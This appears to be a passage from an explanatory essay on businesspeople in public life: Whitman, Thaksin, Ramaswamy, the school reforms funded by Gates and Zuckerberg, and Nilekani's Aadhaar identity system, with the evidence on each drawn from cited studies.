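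The other common explanation is a scandal. On 29 September a former housekeeper, Nicky Diaz Santillan, said that Whitman had employed her for nine years and dismissed her in 2009 after learning that she was in the country illegally. Whitman said she had not known earlier. She had taken a hard line in the primary against employers who hired illegal immigrants, and she needed Latino votes. The Field Poll, a California survey, had the candidates tied at 41% in mid-September and put Brown ahead by 49% to 39% in late October. But Brown had saved his money and started advertising only in September, so his advertisements may account for part of the change.

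Whitman's money got her through the primary and made her known across a state of 37 million people. Voters who already know a candidate learn less from another advertisement, which may explain why her later spending achieved so little. Studies of self-funded candidates test that idea on many more races.

### How Thaksin won

Thaksin was a police officer who leased computers to his own force before he built Shin Corporation, a telecommunications group whose mobile phone and satellite businesses depended on concessions from the Thai government. In 1998 he founded a party, Thai Rak Thai ("Thais Love Thais"). To prepare for an election, the party researched voters much as a company researches customers, using polls, focus groups and meetings with villagers to find out what people wanted. It then reduced the answers to a few easily remembered promises. Hospital visits would cost 30 baht (about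 $0.75), farmers could suspend their debt payments for three years, and every village would get a fund of one million baht for small loans.

Most Thai parties had relied on local politicians who won seats through personal favours, and had seldom campaigned on national policy. Thai Rak Thai won 248 of the 500 seats in January 2001 and soon gained a majority by absorbing smaller parties. Thaksin became the first elected Thai prime minister to complete a four-year term, and in 2005 his party won about three-quarters of the seats.

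Market research cannot fully explain Thaksin's success, since Whitman had plenty of it too. He also had advantages that she lacked. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 had discredited the government he ran against, and a new constitution favoured large parties. He recruited many sitting members of parliament, who brought their local supporters with them, so he also benefited from the old system of personal favours. His research was still valuable because it showed that poor rural voters were a majority and that no party had made them a serious national offer. Whitman was proposing lower spending to an electorate that mostly preferred the other party.

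Thaksin's 2005 win is better evidence of political skill than his first, because by then voters had seen him govern. He had introduced all three policies within about a year of taking office. The economy had also recovered, which would have helped any incumbent. Delivering a public service does not always win votes, as Nandan Nilekani's defeat in India's 2014 parliamentary election showed.

### The 30-baht health scheme

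Thaksin's most popular policy, universal health coverage, came from Sanguan Nitayarumphong, a doctor and health official who had spent years working on the plan and had offered it to politicians. Thaksin adopted it, gave it a memorable price and extended it to every province by November 2001.

According to *The Great Equalizer* (Gruber, Hendren and Townsend, 2013), the reform's increase in hospital funding mattered more than the lower price for patients. About 30% of Thais were already entitled to free care under an older scheme for the poor, the young and the elderly, but hospitals received only about 250 baht a year for each of them and had little reason to treat them. The new scheme paid hospitals 1,200 baht a year for each person it covered. Another 50% of Thais had no insurance through the old scheme or an employer, and for them the cost of a visit fell to 30 baht. The remaining 20%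 had insurance through their jobs and were hardly affected.

That last group made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. Before the reform, members of the old scheme were 0.85 percentage points less likely than people with job-based cover to have stayed in hospital in the past year. Afterwards they were 0.03 points more likely. This 0.88-point change is a 12% rise in hospital stays among the poor, although the price they paid had not changed. Stays rose by about 8% among the previously uninsured, some of whom switched from private to public hospitals. The increase was largest among babies and women aged 20 to 30 from the old scheme, at 2.17 points.

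Gruber and colleagues then looked at deaths in the first year of life. Before 2001, provinces where more people belonged to the old scheme had higher infant mortality. After the reform that relationship disappeared. In a poorer province with 10 percentage points more of its people in the old scheme than another province, infant deaths fell by 0.65 per 1,000 births relative to the other province between 1999–2000 and 2002–2003.

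Thaksin's other policies might have produced the same pattern, since he also set out to raise incomes in poor areas. But the estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed for each province's economic output, and the village loans went to every province on the same terms. Incomplete records are a bigger worry. Official registers showed about 6.5 infant deaths per 1,000 births, less than half the World Bank's estimate. The researchers argue that more hospital births would make the reporting of deaths more complete in poor provinces, so their own estimate would be too low.

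The study's firm result is that the gap in infant mortality between provinces closed. If the reform had no effect on infant mortality where nobody had belonged to the old scheme, it cut the national rate by about 2 deaths per 1,000 births, or 13% to 30% depending on which mortality figure is right. But the registers show no clear drop in the national rate, and the method cannot rule out that mortality rose in richer provinces, whose hospitals gained less money. The researchers think this is unlikely because hospital use increased there too and doctors they spoke to had not noticed worse care.

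The scheme also survived Thaksin's removal, because tens of millions of people had come to rely on it. The government that the army installed in 2006 kept it and even abolished the 30-baht fee.

### Conflicts of interest, the "war on drugs" and the coup

Thaksin once said that managing a country was the same as managing a company. His critics objected that he was running a company and the country at the same time. In December 2000 Thailand's anti-corruption commission found that he had concealed assets, including shares he had put in the names of his household staff. The Constitutional Court cleared him in August 2001 by eight votes to seven. His family kept control of Shin Corporation while his government regulated its markets. In January 2006 the family sold its stake to Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the sale. A law raising the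 limit on foreign ownership of telecommunications companies had taken effect days earlier.

In 2010 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that Thaksin had used government policy to benefit his family's company, Shin. Its examples included changes to telephone concessions and a state loan to Myanmar that paid for services from Shin's satellite business. The court confiscated about $1.4 billion. Thaksin called the case political, and judges and officials opposed to him did gain influence after the coup, but the overlap between his policies and his family's holdings is publicly documented.

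Thaksin's management style did the most harm in February 2003, when he declared a three-month "war on drugs". Officials drew up blacklists of suspected dealers. The government set each province a target for cutting the number of names on its list and threatened to remove governors and police chiefs who fell short. A name came off the list if the suspect was arrested, surrendered or died, so the target gave armed officials a reason not to ask how a suspect had died.

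A later inquiry counted about 2,800 killings in those three months and found that more than half of the victims had no known connection with drugs. The military government that had overthrown Thaksin set up the inquiry and had a motive to blame him, but human rights groups had already reported more than 2,000 deaths while he was in office. Thaksin's government said that dealers had killed one another to stop them from informing, while human rights groups blamed the police for many of the deaths. Polls at the time found that most Thais supported the campaign.

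The tax-free sale to Temasek set off large protests in Bangkok. Thaksin called an early election for April 2006, but the main opposition parties boycotted it and the courts annulled the result. On 19 September, while he was in New York for a United Nations meeting, the army seized power. Most of his voters stayed loyal after the coup, and parties allied with him won the next elections in 2007 and 2011. Court rulings and another coup, in 2014, removed those governments too.

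Thaksin spent 15 years abroad and returned in August 2023 to face an eight-year sentence for corruption and abuse of power, which the king reduced to one year. He served the first months in a police hospital, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that this time did not count towards his sentence and sent him to prison. He was released on probation on 11 May 2026. A royal pardon took effect on 3 June, and the corrections department now regards his sentence as complete (Xinhua, *Former Thai PM Thaksin set free after royal pardon*, 2026). Under a Supreme Court ruling, he still owes tax on the Shin sale, and the South China Morning Post reported a new dispute over his debts in June (*Thailand's Thaksin officially free but faces new multimillion tax battle*, 2026). His party, Pheu Thai, was in the governing coalition, but his family said he might want to leave politics (Saksornchai, *Former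 Thai PM freed early from parole after receiving royal pardon*, 2026).

### Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio

The most recent candidate of this kind, Vivek Ramaswamy, founded the biotechnology company Roivant Sciences, which bought drugs that other companies had stopped developing and tried to bring them to market. He was the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio in 2026, with Donald Trump's endorsement. He lost to Amy Acton, a doctor who had run the state's health department and who became the first Democrat in 20 years to win the office.

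Acton led Ramaswamy by 50.7% to 46% with 81% of the votes counted, Skinner (2026) reported in *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad*. A day after the election, *Ohio handed Vivek Ramaswamy the humiliation he deserved. Good riddance* (2026), a hostile opinion article, put the final margin at nearly eight points and said Ramaswamy had lent his campaign more than $41 million. He and his allies spent more than $100 million against Acton, according to Salem News' *Democrat Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's race* (2026).

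Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points two years earlier, so the state swung by almost 19 points. Some of that swing was not Ramaswamy's doing, because Democrats gained across the country in November 2026. Skinner points to Trump's falling approval and the cost of living. But Ramaswamy also made a mistake in October, when his campaign ran an advertisement in which Acton's estranged mother disputed her daughter's account of a hard childhood. Politicians from both parties condemned it.

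## Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg's attempts to improve American schools

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, could influence public education without votes because they could offer school systems money. The Gates Foundation paid for small high schools from the late 1990s until 2008, and for new ways of rating and rewarding teachers from 2009 to 2016. Zuckerberg gave $100 million to the schools of Newark, New Jersey, in 2010.

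Small schools in New York sent more teenagers to college. The teacher programme had almost no effect on what pupils learned. Newark's pupils eventually made faster progress in English but not in maths, and most of the English gain came from pupils moving to better schools.

### Why small schools crowd both ends of a ranking

The Gates Foundation hoped that smaller high schools would raise graduation rates and prepare more pupils for college. It paid some districts to open new schools and others to split up large ones. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the effort nationwide, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019).

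Supporters of small schools often pointed out that an unusually large share of the best-scoring schools were small. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, argued that this was a statistical trap. Test averages jump around more in a small school than in a large one, because a handful of unusually strong or weak pupils can shift them. A standard formula gives the size of the jumps:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of pupils)

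The standard deviation is the typical spread of pupils' scores. The standard error is the typical distance between a school's average and the average it would have if luck played no part. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 points:

- With 100 pupils, the standard error is 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points.
- With 1,600 pupils, it is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 points.

Suppose that all the schools in a state are equally good, and the state gives an award to any school that averages at least 20 points above the norm. For a school of 100 pupils, 20 points is two standard errors, and chance produces a lead that large about once in 44 tries. For a school of 1,600, it is eight standard errors, which practically never happens. Every award would go to a small school, but small schools would also fill the list of those 20 points below the norm. Real schools differ in quality and intake too, so small schools dominate real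 lists less.

Wainer and his colleague Harris Zwerling found this pattern in Pennsylvania. Of the 50 schools with the best fifth-grade reading scores, six were among the smallest 3% in the state, when one or two would be expected. But nine of the 50 worst were also among the smallest. Overall, fifth-grade scores hardly varied with school size. In eleventh grade, pupils at larger schools did better, and Wainer suggested this was because large high schools can offer more courses and more specialised teachers. His example was Mountlake Terrace High School near Seattle, which used a Gates grant of almost $1 million to divide 1,800 pupils among five schools. Pupils complained that each new school had only one English teacher and one maths teacher.

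Wainer described the small-schools programme as more than a billion dollars spent on a statistical mistake. He was right that the rankings were no reason to build small schools, but this does not mean that small schools fail. A chart of size against scores is weak evidence of how the same teenager would do in a different school, and large high schools may score well because many are in prosperous suburbs.

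The foundation was already changing course. In October 2005 it announced that it would put less emphasis on breaking up large schools, and in 2008 it stopped its grants for small schools, citing disappointing rates of college readiness, as Chalkbeat (2012) reported. Gates wrote in his 2009 annual letter that many of the schools "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way". A commentary in Education Week (2010) objected that he had overlooked several networks of small schools that did well, such as High Tech High in San Diego, where every graduate had been admitted to college. But families had chosen those schools, so their children may have been more likely to do well at any school.

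### New York's lotteries

New York City provided a much better test. From 2002 it opened more than 100 small high schools, each with about 100 pupils per year group and no entrance requirements. The Gates Foundation was the lead donor and gave at least $135 million. Many of the schools had more applicants than places, so the city's admissions system chose among similar applicants more or less at random. Researchers could therefore compare applicants who won a place with similar applicants who didn't, much as in a randomised trial.

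MDRC, a non-profit research firm, followed the small schools for years. *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?* (Bloom and Unterman, 2021) found that, among 12,130 lottery participants, a place at a small school raised the graduation rate by 9.5 percentage points. The gain appeared in many groups of pupils. The same gain across all the small schools, which expected to enrol about 45,000 pupils at a time, would mean roughly 1,000 extra graduates a year.

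MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) gives the latest results, which cover 16,000 pupils who started high school between 2005 and 2008. Small schools raised the share going straight to college by 9.5 percentage points and the share earning a degree by 2.5 points. In the comparison group, 43% went to college. The researchers found no effect on employment or earnings, but they stopped following people six years after their scheduled high school graduation, when many were still studying.

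The Gates Foundation paid for MDRC's research, but this is less worrying because the comparison depended on lotteries rather than the researchers' judgement. Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* reports that economists at Duke University and MIT also studied the lotteries and found benefits.

Bloom and Unterman found that the schools did not increase annual operating costs. FutureEd, an education think tank, says the schools cost more per pupil but less per graduate, because more of their pupils finished in four years.

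It is less clear that small size caused the improvement. Organisations had to compete for the right to open a school, and the winners received start-up money and help with hiring. They promised demanding lessons, close relationships between teachers and pupils, and links with local employers or charities. The lotteries measure the combined effect of these features and small size. Splitting an existing school into five, as at Mountlake Terrace, reduces size but does not necessarily add the other features.

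The comparison also leaves out pupils who never entered a lottery. MDRC did not compare the new schools with the large, failing ones they replaced, so replacing those schools may have helped more than the lottery results suggest. But if the closures pushed struggling pupils into the remaining large schools, the lottery losers would have done worse there, making the advantage of winning look bigger than it was.

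Gates funded small schools in New York that worked, but he stopped before there was evidence that they did. He does not deserve all the credit. City officials ran the programme, non-profit groups such as New Visions for Public Schools helped design the schools, and New York had started opening small schools in the 1990s. But the foundation's money helped the city do this on a large scale, and the gains lasted into college, which is true of few school reforms of any size.

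### Rating and rewarding teachers

The foundation next turned to teachers. Its Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching began in 2009 in three school districts (Hillsborough County in Florida, Memphis in Tennessee and Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania) and four California networks of charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently of the local district. The stated aim was to give poor and minority pupils better teachers so that more of them would finish high school and go to college.

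Each district or network had to rate its teachers by combining classroom observations with the progress of their pupils on tests. It then had to use the ratings in almost every decision about staff:

- whom to hire, keep or dismiss, and which teachers to place with the neediest pupils
- what training each teacher needed
- who should receive bonuses or better-paid jobs coaching colleagues

The foundation asked RAND, a research institute, and the American Institutes for Research (AIR) to evaluate the programme. They surveyed teachers and heads, tracked who stayed and who left, and compared pupils' test scores and graduation rates with those at similar schools outside the programme. They published their final report in 2018. An updated summary by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, put the total cost at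 $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million. Most of the other $360 million came from the districts' and networks' own budgets and from federal grants, so the programme used more public money than private.

Pupils gained little from it. By 2014–15, test scores and graduation rates were mostly no different from those at similar schools. English results improved for high school pupils in Pittsburgh and the charter networks, but maths results got worse for the charter networks' younger pupils. Poor and minority pupils were no more likely to have an effective teacher than before.

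The ratings were part of the problem. By the end, most of the districts and networks classed only 1% or 2% of their teachers as ineffective. Teaching may have improved, but Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that observers had become more generous. About 1% of teachers lost their jobs for poor performance in 2015–16. Teachers with low ratings became more likely to leave, but there were too few of them for this to raise the average. Teachers with high ratings were no more likely to stay.

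Bonuses also had little effect. In Hillsborough County, 90% of teachers agreed that outstanding teachers should earn more, but only 32% said the district's pay system motivated them to improve. Training was hard to match to each teacher's weaknesses, partly because the ratings were not detailed enough to identify those weaknesses. Teachers also had a reason to distrust the observations, since their managers used the same ones to help teachers and to decide whom to keep.

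The evaluation may have missed some benefits. Three of the four states introduced their own teacher ratings at about the same time, so many of the comparison schools were trying something similar. If ratings help pupils, both groups would have improved, and the difference between them would look small. But since many districts could have adopted ratings without Gates, the comparison is still a fair guide to what the foundation's extra money achieved.

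Stecher and colleagues suggest that the programme may have failed because no district carried out the whole plan and nobody had a successful example to copy, but they do not claim to know the cause. Gates's foundation committed seven school systems to an untested plan that took seven years to carry out, whereas a software company can test a new feature on some of its users and drop it within days if it fails.

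### Zuckerberg's gift to Newark

New Jersey had run Newark's schools since 1995 because of their poor results. In 2010 the city's Democratic mayor, Cory Booker, and the state's Republican governor, Chris Christie, were looking for money to overhaul the schools. Zuckerberg, who had not yet made a major charitable gift, agreed to give $100 million, and the three men announced the gift on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* that September. Zuckerberg said he wanted Newark to become "a symbol that can be replicated across the whole country", according to CBS News' *Newark School Parents*.

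Zuckerberg left the details to others. According to Hack Education (2011), he told reporters there were "no earmarks" on the money and described it as an investment in "great leaders", Booker above all. Tomassini (2012) explained in *Q&A: How Facebook Money Is Used for Newark Schools* that each dollar became available only when another donor matched it. The matching gifts brought the total to $200 million, and a new charity, the Foundation for Newark's Future, distributed it. The $200 million was only about 4% of what the district would spend over the next five years.

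The journalist Dale Russakoff traced how the money was spent in her book *The Prize*. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million donation to Newark public schools failed miserably*, $89.2 million went to labour and contract costs and $57.6 million to charter schools, together almost three-quarters of the total. Consultants received $20 million in the first two years, and many of them charged $1,000 a day, according to Philanthropy Daily.

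The teachers' contract alone cost $48 million, including $31 million in back pay, according to the foundation's figures in Mooney's *What's Become Of Zuckerberg's $100m Gift To Newark Schools*. The back pay helped persuade the union to accept bonuses for highly rated teachers and a new rating system, though it did nothing directly for classrooms. Under the new contract, Newark kept a larger share of its highly rated teachers than of its other teachers, which the Gates programme had tried and failed to do.

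Christie appointed Cami Anderson, a New York school official, to run the district in 2011. She replaced more than half of the head teachers within three years. Between 2012 and 2014 she closed 11 schools for younger pupils, and restaffed and reorganised others. From 2014 parents could apply to district schools and most charter schools on a single form. Before that, a child's address had decided which district school they attended. The share of pupils in charter schools doubled from 14% in 2011 to 28% in 2016.

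Many residents were furious, particularly about the closures. Anderson answered to the governor, so Newark's voters could not remove her. In May 2014 they elected a new mayor, Ras Baraka, a principal whose campaign focused on opposing the school reforms, according to WNYC's *Whatever Happened to Mark Zuckerberg $100 Million Gift to Newark's Schools?* (2014). Booker had left for the US Senate by then. Anderson resigned in 2015, and in 2017 the state agreed to return control of the schools to Newark.

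### What happened to Newark's test scores

The best evidence on the reforms comes from *School District Reform in Newark*, by Chin, Kane and colleagues (2019). They measured how much pupils in grades 4 to 8 (mostly aged 9 to 14) improved on state tests each year. They compared Newark's pupils, including those in charter schools, with pupils elsewhere in New Jersey who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds and attended similar schools. They then used a form of difference-in-differences to measure how much the gap between the two groups had changed since 2010 and 2011, before the main reforms began.

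The table gives the change in yearly progress in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an estimate that chance alone would rarely produce.

| School year ending | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −0.021 | −0.048* |
| 2013 | −0.034* | −0.081* |
| 2014 | −0.066* | −0.042 |
| 2015 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| 2016 | +0.070* | −0.036 |

Pupils made slower progress for three years, while schools were closing and staff were changing. By 2016, progress in English was faster than before the reforms. The gain of 0.07 standard deviations would lift an average pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile, similar to the benefit of having an experienced teacher instead of a beginner. Progress in maths was not clearly different from before the reforms.

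A child who entered grade 4 in autumn 2011 went through all five of these years. The yearly figures add up to −0.01 for English and −0.16 for maths. These sums do not estimate the child's overall gain or loss, because the effects of a good or bad year fade, and Chin and colleagues did not calculate such an estimate. But the good result in 2016 came after several bad years, and the children who had those bad years did not necessarily benefit later.

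Just over 60% of Newark's improvement in English came from pupils moving to schools where children made faster progress. These moves added 0.043 standard deviations, and improvement within schools added 0.026. In maths, the moves also added 0.043, but progress within schools fell by 0.080, so results would have been clearly worse than before without the moves.

The moves helped because Newark already had some exceptionally good charter schools. Before the reforms, their pupils gained 0.32 standard deviations more a year in maths, and 0.22 more in English, than similar pupils elsewhere in the state. The charter schools became less effective as they expanded, particularly in maths, but remained well ahead of the district's schools. Closing weak schools contributed a smaller part of the gain.

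The recovery is hard to interpret because New Jersey introduced a new test in 2015, the same year that Newark's scores jumped. Newark had adopted teaching materials suited to the new test earlier than many other districts, so some of the jump might reflect learning that the old test had missed. Many families also refused to let their children take the new test, but this probably doesn't explain the jump, because the schools with the most missing scores did not improve the most.

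Mark Weber and Bruce Baker pointed out in a critique for the National Education Policy Center that other poor districts in New Jersey also improved in English. Those districts gained 0.026 standard deviations between the baseline years and 2016, while Newark gained 0.070, a difference of 0.044. In maths, Newark did slightly worse than those districts, by 0.022. Newark probably improved more in English than comparable places, but the effect was smaller than the headline figure of 0.070.

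Zuckerberg's education fund paid for the research by Chin and colleagues, who still reported three years of losses and no gain in maths. Chalkbeat's *The $100 million question* (2017) described a separate analysis, which found that more pupils finished high school in 2016 and 2017 after four years with little change. That analysis came from a local foundation, and a rise in one city's graduation rate could have many causes.

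### Newark since 2016

Later research strengthens the case for the charter schools. When a school has more applicants than places, Newark's single application system uses random numbers to decide who gets in. Winters (2020), in *Charter Schools in Newark*, used those numbers to compare otherwise similar pupils. A year after enrolling in a charter school, pupils scored 0.263 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.246 higher in English than they would have in a district school. The benefits were largest at schools run by two national networks, KIPP and Uncommon Schools. Winters published the report through the Manhattan Institute, which favours charter schools, and his reconstruction of the city's assignment process matched only 85% of its decisions. Even so, his results fit the earlier finding that pupils gained by moving.

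They don't prove that Zuckerberg caused the gain. His money helped charter schools expand, but good ones were operating in Newark before 2010, and Christie's administration wanted more of them. Some of the expansion would probably have happened anyway. Baraka went further in 2017 and denied any "causal relationship" between the gift and the development of the traditional public schools. The evidence on maths within existing schools gives little reason to disagree with him.

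Charter expansion slowed once the politics changed. In 2019 Newark's new superintendent, Roger León, asked the state to restrain charter growth, and a new governor, Phil Murphy, refused several requests to expand, according to Charter Library's *Newark Chapter 9*, a history by a supporter of charter schools. Pupils who had already moved to charters kept their places, but the shift to charters, which had contributed most to Newark's improvement, could no longer continue freely.

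Most children in Newark still fall short of the state's standards. In spring 2026, 35.7% of pupils in the city's district and charter schools met the standard in English and 30.1% in maths, according to Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026). Olander (2026) reported in *Newark students show academic growth* that only 13.7% of eighth graders in the district's own schools were proficient in maths. New Jersey had changed its tests again, so these figures can't be compared with earlier ones, and they don't measure the effect of a gift made 16 years earlier. But Newark is still far from being the national model Zuckerberg had hoped for.

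### What the two donors concluded and what they fund now

In 2014, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised another $120 million for schools in poor parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. Fortune (2014) reported that they said they had learned a lot from Newark. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the lesson they emphasised was to involve the local community.

They also supported two free private schools in the Bay Area that combined teaching with health care and social services and involved families more closely. In 2025, after ten years and $100 million, the schools announced that they would close the following year. They still depended on their founders' money because they had failed to find other donors, according to Jacobs, in *Zuckerbergs give up on holistic, trauma-informed, culturally responsive schools*.

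Education is now a smaller part of Zuckerberg and Chan's philanthropy. They said in *An update from our founders* that Biohub, their biomedical research organisation, would be their main philanthropic effort. Fortune (2026) reported that their charity cut about 70 jobs as it made the change. Their remaining education work moved in 2025 to Learning Commons, which builds AI tools for schools and for companies that make educational software. Learning Commons' *Our Mission* describes the problem as getting research about learning into classrooms.

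Gates was more specific about his mistakes. In a 2017 speech in Cleveland, he said that small schools had worked in some places, but that closing old schools and replacing them had cost too much and caused too much political conflict. He also said the foundation would stop funding new projects based on rating teachers. Instead, it would support groups of schools that chose their own solutions, starting with $93 million for 21 groups, according to Center for Jobs' *Educators Learn Early Results Of Gates Initiative To Improve Student Outcomes*. The change was a sensible response to the teacher programme, but it fits the New York results less well, since the schools there did what the foundation had originally hoped.

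The foundation has changed its priorities twice more since then. In 2022 it promised $1.1 billion over four years for maths teaching, its entire schools budget through 2026, District Administration reported. In July 2026 it made maths part of a broader plan to help young people earn qualifications that lead to good jobs, Klein (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation Puts Heavier Emphasis on Career Readiness*. The foundation plans to close in 2045, which gives the new strategy about 19 years, according to the Gates Foundation's *The next chapter of our U.S. education work*. None of its earlier strategies for American schools lasted that long, and MDRC took more than a decade to measure how the small schools had affected their first pupils.

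## Nandan Nilekani and India's national identity system

Unlike Gates and Zuckerberg, who paid other people to reform schools, Nandan Nilekani left his company and ran a public programme himself. He had co-founded Infosys, which became India's second-largest software exporter, and was its chief executive from 2002 to 2007. In June 2009 the government appointed him chairman of the new Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), with the rank of a cabinet minister, Rediff reported. When he left in March 2014, about 600 million people had the authority's twelve-digit identity number, called Aadhaar ("foundation" in Hindi). Nearly every adult in India now has one.

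### Why India wanted a new number

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Nandan Nilekani* (2020), Nilekani recalls that politicians challenged him to create the national identity number he had called for in his book *Imagining India*. He gives two reasons for the project. In some states half of all births went unregistered, so people could not prove who they were when they moved to a new city or wanted a bank account. Welfare lists also contained invented people and real people entered twice, so officials could steal the benefits paid in those names.

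Existing identity documents each covered only part of India's population of about 1.2 billion. In 2008, some 500 million people had voter cards, 220 million had ration cards, 70 million had tax cards and 40 million had passports, according to the Reach Project (2017). But many people who lacked one of these documents had another. UIDAI disclosed in 2015 that only about 0.03% of the Aadhaar numbers issued by then had gone to people with no earlier document. Aadhaar gave hundreds of millions of people a better identity document, but nearly all of them already had some form of identification.

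Officials had been working on a similar scheme since 2006, and the government set up UIDAI five months before it appointed Nilekani. India would probably have had some kind of national number without him, but he can take credit for the system's design and the speed at which it spread.

### How Aadhaar works

To enrol, a resident goes to an enrolment centre with identity papers or with an approved "introducer" who will vouch for them. An operator records the person's name, address, date of birth and sex, takes a photograph, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. Manual work wears fingerprints down, so the irises provide a second check. The operator's computer encrypts the record and sends it to a central database.

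UIDAI's computers then compare the newcomer's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. When the database held 600 million people, a million enrolments a day required 600 trillion comparisons a day. If the computers find no match, UIDAI issues a number. If they find one, staff examine the two records and reject the new enrolment if it is a true duplicate.

The computers can miss a person who enrols twice, which UIDAI (2012) estimated would happen with 0.035% of duplicates. They can also wrongly match a new applicant with someone else already enrolled. UIDAI put that rate at 0.057%, or about 570 cases for staff to review on a day with a million enrolments, according to the Deccan Herald.

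False matches become more common as the database grows, because each stored record is another chance of a coincidence. If ξ is the chance that two different people's biometrics match, and n people are already enrolled, the chance that a newcomer matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − ξ)ⁿ

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, put UIDAI's figures into this formula. With 84 million people enrolled, UIDAI's specified accuracy allowed false matches for at most 0.0097% of newcomers, but the measured rate was about six times higher. If ξ stayed at the measured level, a database of 1.2 billion people would wrongly flag about 0.8% of newcomers, or one in 121. Careful staff could still clear those people, but they would have to check more than 8,000 cases a day instead of 570.

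Some duplicates did get through. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed the system in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021). UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, roughly 0.04% of the total. The auditor also found that UIDAI had issued numbers to different residents with the same biometric data, and said that faulty records remained in the database.

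*Authentication* is a much simpler task. A shopkeeper or bank clerk enters a customer's number and scans the customer's finger. UIDAI's computers compare that print only with the one stored under the same number and return a yes or no. A customer can also use an iris scan or a code sent to a mobile phone.

In the last step, a resident asks a bank to link an account to their Aadhaar number. A welfare department can then send a payment to the number without knowing the account details. By the time of Nilekani's interview, 600 to 700 million people had linked an account, so the government could pay them directly instead of passing cash through several layers of officials.

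### How it spread and survived a change of government

UIDAI relied on state governments, banks and other bodies, known as registrars, to enrol most people. It paid the registrars about 50 rupees (roughly $1) for each successful enrolment, and they hired private firms to run the centres. The payments gave thousands of organisations a reason to enrol people quickly, but also rewarded careless and dishonest work. By 2017 UIDAI had blacklisted about 49,000 operators for offences such as overcharging and entering false data.

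The authority also asked for very little information. A 2010 bill barred it from collecting data on race, religion, caste, language, income or health, according to PRS Legislative Research. Aadhaar did not certify citizenship either, which many people without birth certificates could not have proved. This let Nilekani keep the project out of India's bitter arguments about who belongs there, and made enrolment quicker.

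Nilekani bought technology as an experienced software executive would. According to Gelb and Clark's *Performance Lessons from India's Universal Identification Program* (2013), UIDAI published open standards and made suppliers compete, which kept costs modest and prevented any one company from locking it in. But Gelb and Clark also concluded that a national identity programme's success depends more on its processes than on its technology. Nilekani hired engineers who had worked in Silicon Valley and put them alongside senior civil servants, and he remembers a lot of mistrust between the two groups at first. His chief executive, Ram Sewak Sharma, was a career official who wrote software as a hobby. Sharma later headed the telecoms regulator when it blocked Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service.

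The project had powerful opponents. The home ministry was collecting biometrics for its own population register, and in January 2012 the cabinet settled the dispute by dividing the country between the ministry and Nilekani's agency. In December 2011, a parliamentary committee chaired by a member of the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had rejected the 2010 bill, so Aadhaar had no law of its own. Narendra Modi, the BJP's candidate for prime minister in 2014, called Aadhaar a political gimmick.

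Modi won, and Nilekani went to see him that July. Within days the new government decided to keep Aadhaar. Nilekani remembers Modi as a big supporter, but Modi also had practical reasons to keep it, since more than half the country had already enrolled and direct payments promised to save money. In 2016 his government passed the Aadhaar Act as a money bill, so the upper house, where the government lacked a majority, could not block it.

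### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The strongest evidence that biometric payments can help poor people comes from a related system, a smartcard project that the state of Andhra Pradesh began in 2006, rather than from Aadhaar itself. The cards stored a person's fingerprints and bank details, and the state used them to pay pensions and the wages of people on a national scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of work a year.

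Officials could steal from the work scheme. Suppose a labourer had earned 100 rupees. The official who kept the attendance sheet could report 150, pay the labourer 90 and pocket 60. He could also report work by someone who had done none and keep the whole wage. Economists call the share of benefits that does not reach the people entitled to it *leakage*.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to choose by lottery which subdistricts would get the cards first. *Building State Capacity* (2016) compares 112 early subdistricts with 45 that waited more than two years, in an area of about 19 million people. It measures leakage by checking official payment records against what households said they had received.

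After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went through the new system. The results below include the other half as well.

| | Work scheme | Pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in leakage | 12.7 percentage points (41%) | 2.8 percentage points (47%) |
| Value of that fall per year | $38.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Cost of the system per year | $4 million | $2.3 million |
| Recipients who preferred the new system | 90% | 93% |

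Households' earnings from the work scheme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more on it. Workers got their money six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The share of households with work on the scheme also rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42%, apparently because officials could no longer list fake workers and had to employ real people.

The smartcard project both introduced fingerprint checks and moved payment from distant post offices to women living in the villages. In villages that had switched, people without a card got the same faster service as people with one, so the new paymasters probably made it faster. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint checks reduced it. But cards were not assigned by lottery within a village, so this last comparison is weaker evidence than the main results.

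Local officials, who were losing income, passed complaints about the cards to their superiors, and in 2013 the state nearly scrapped the project. Muralidharan and colleagues say their findings helped save it.

### Aadhaar and food rations in Jharkhand

In the eastern state of Jharkhand, poor families buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers. From 2016 the state required a family member to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check before collecting the ration. The three economists again arranged for the state to introduce the requirement in random order, this time across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. They published the results in 2025.

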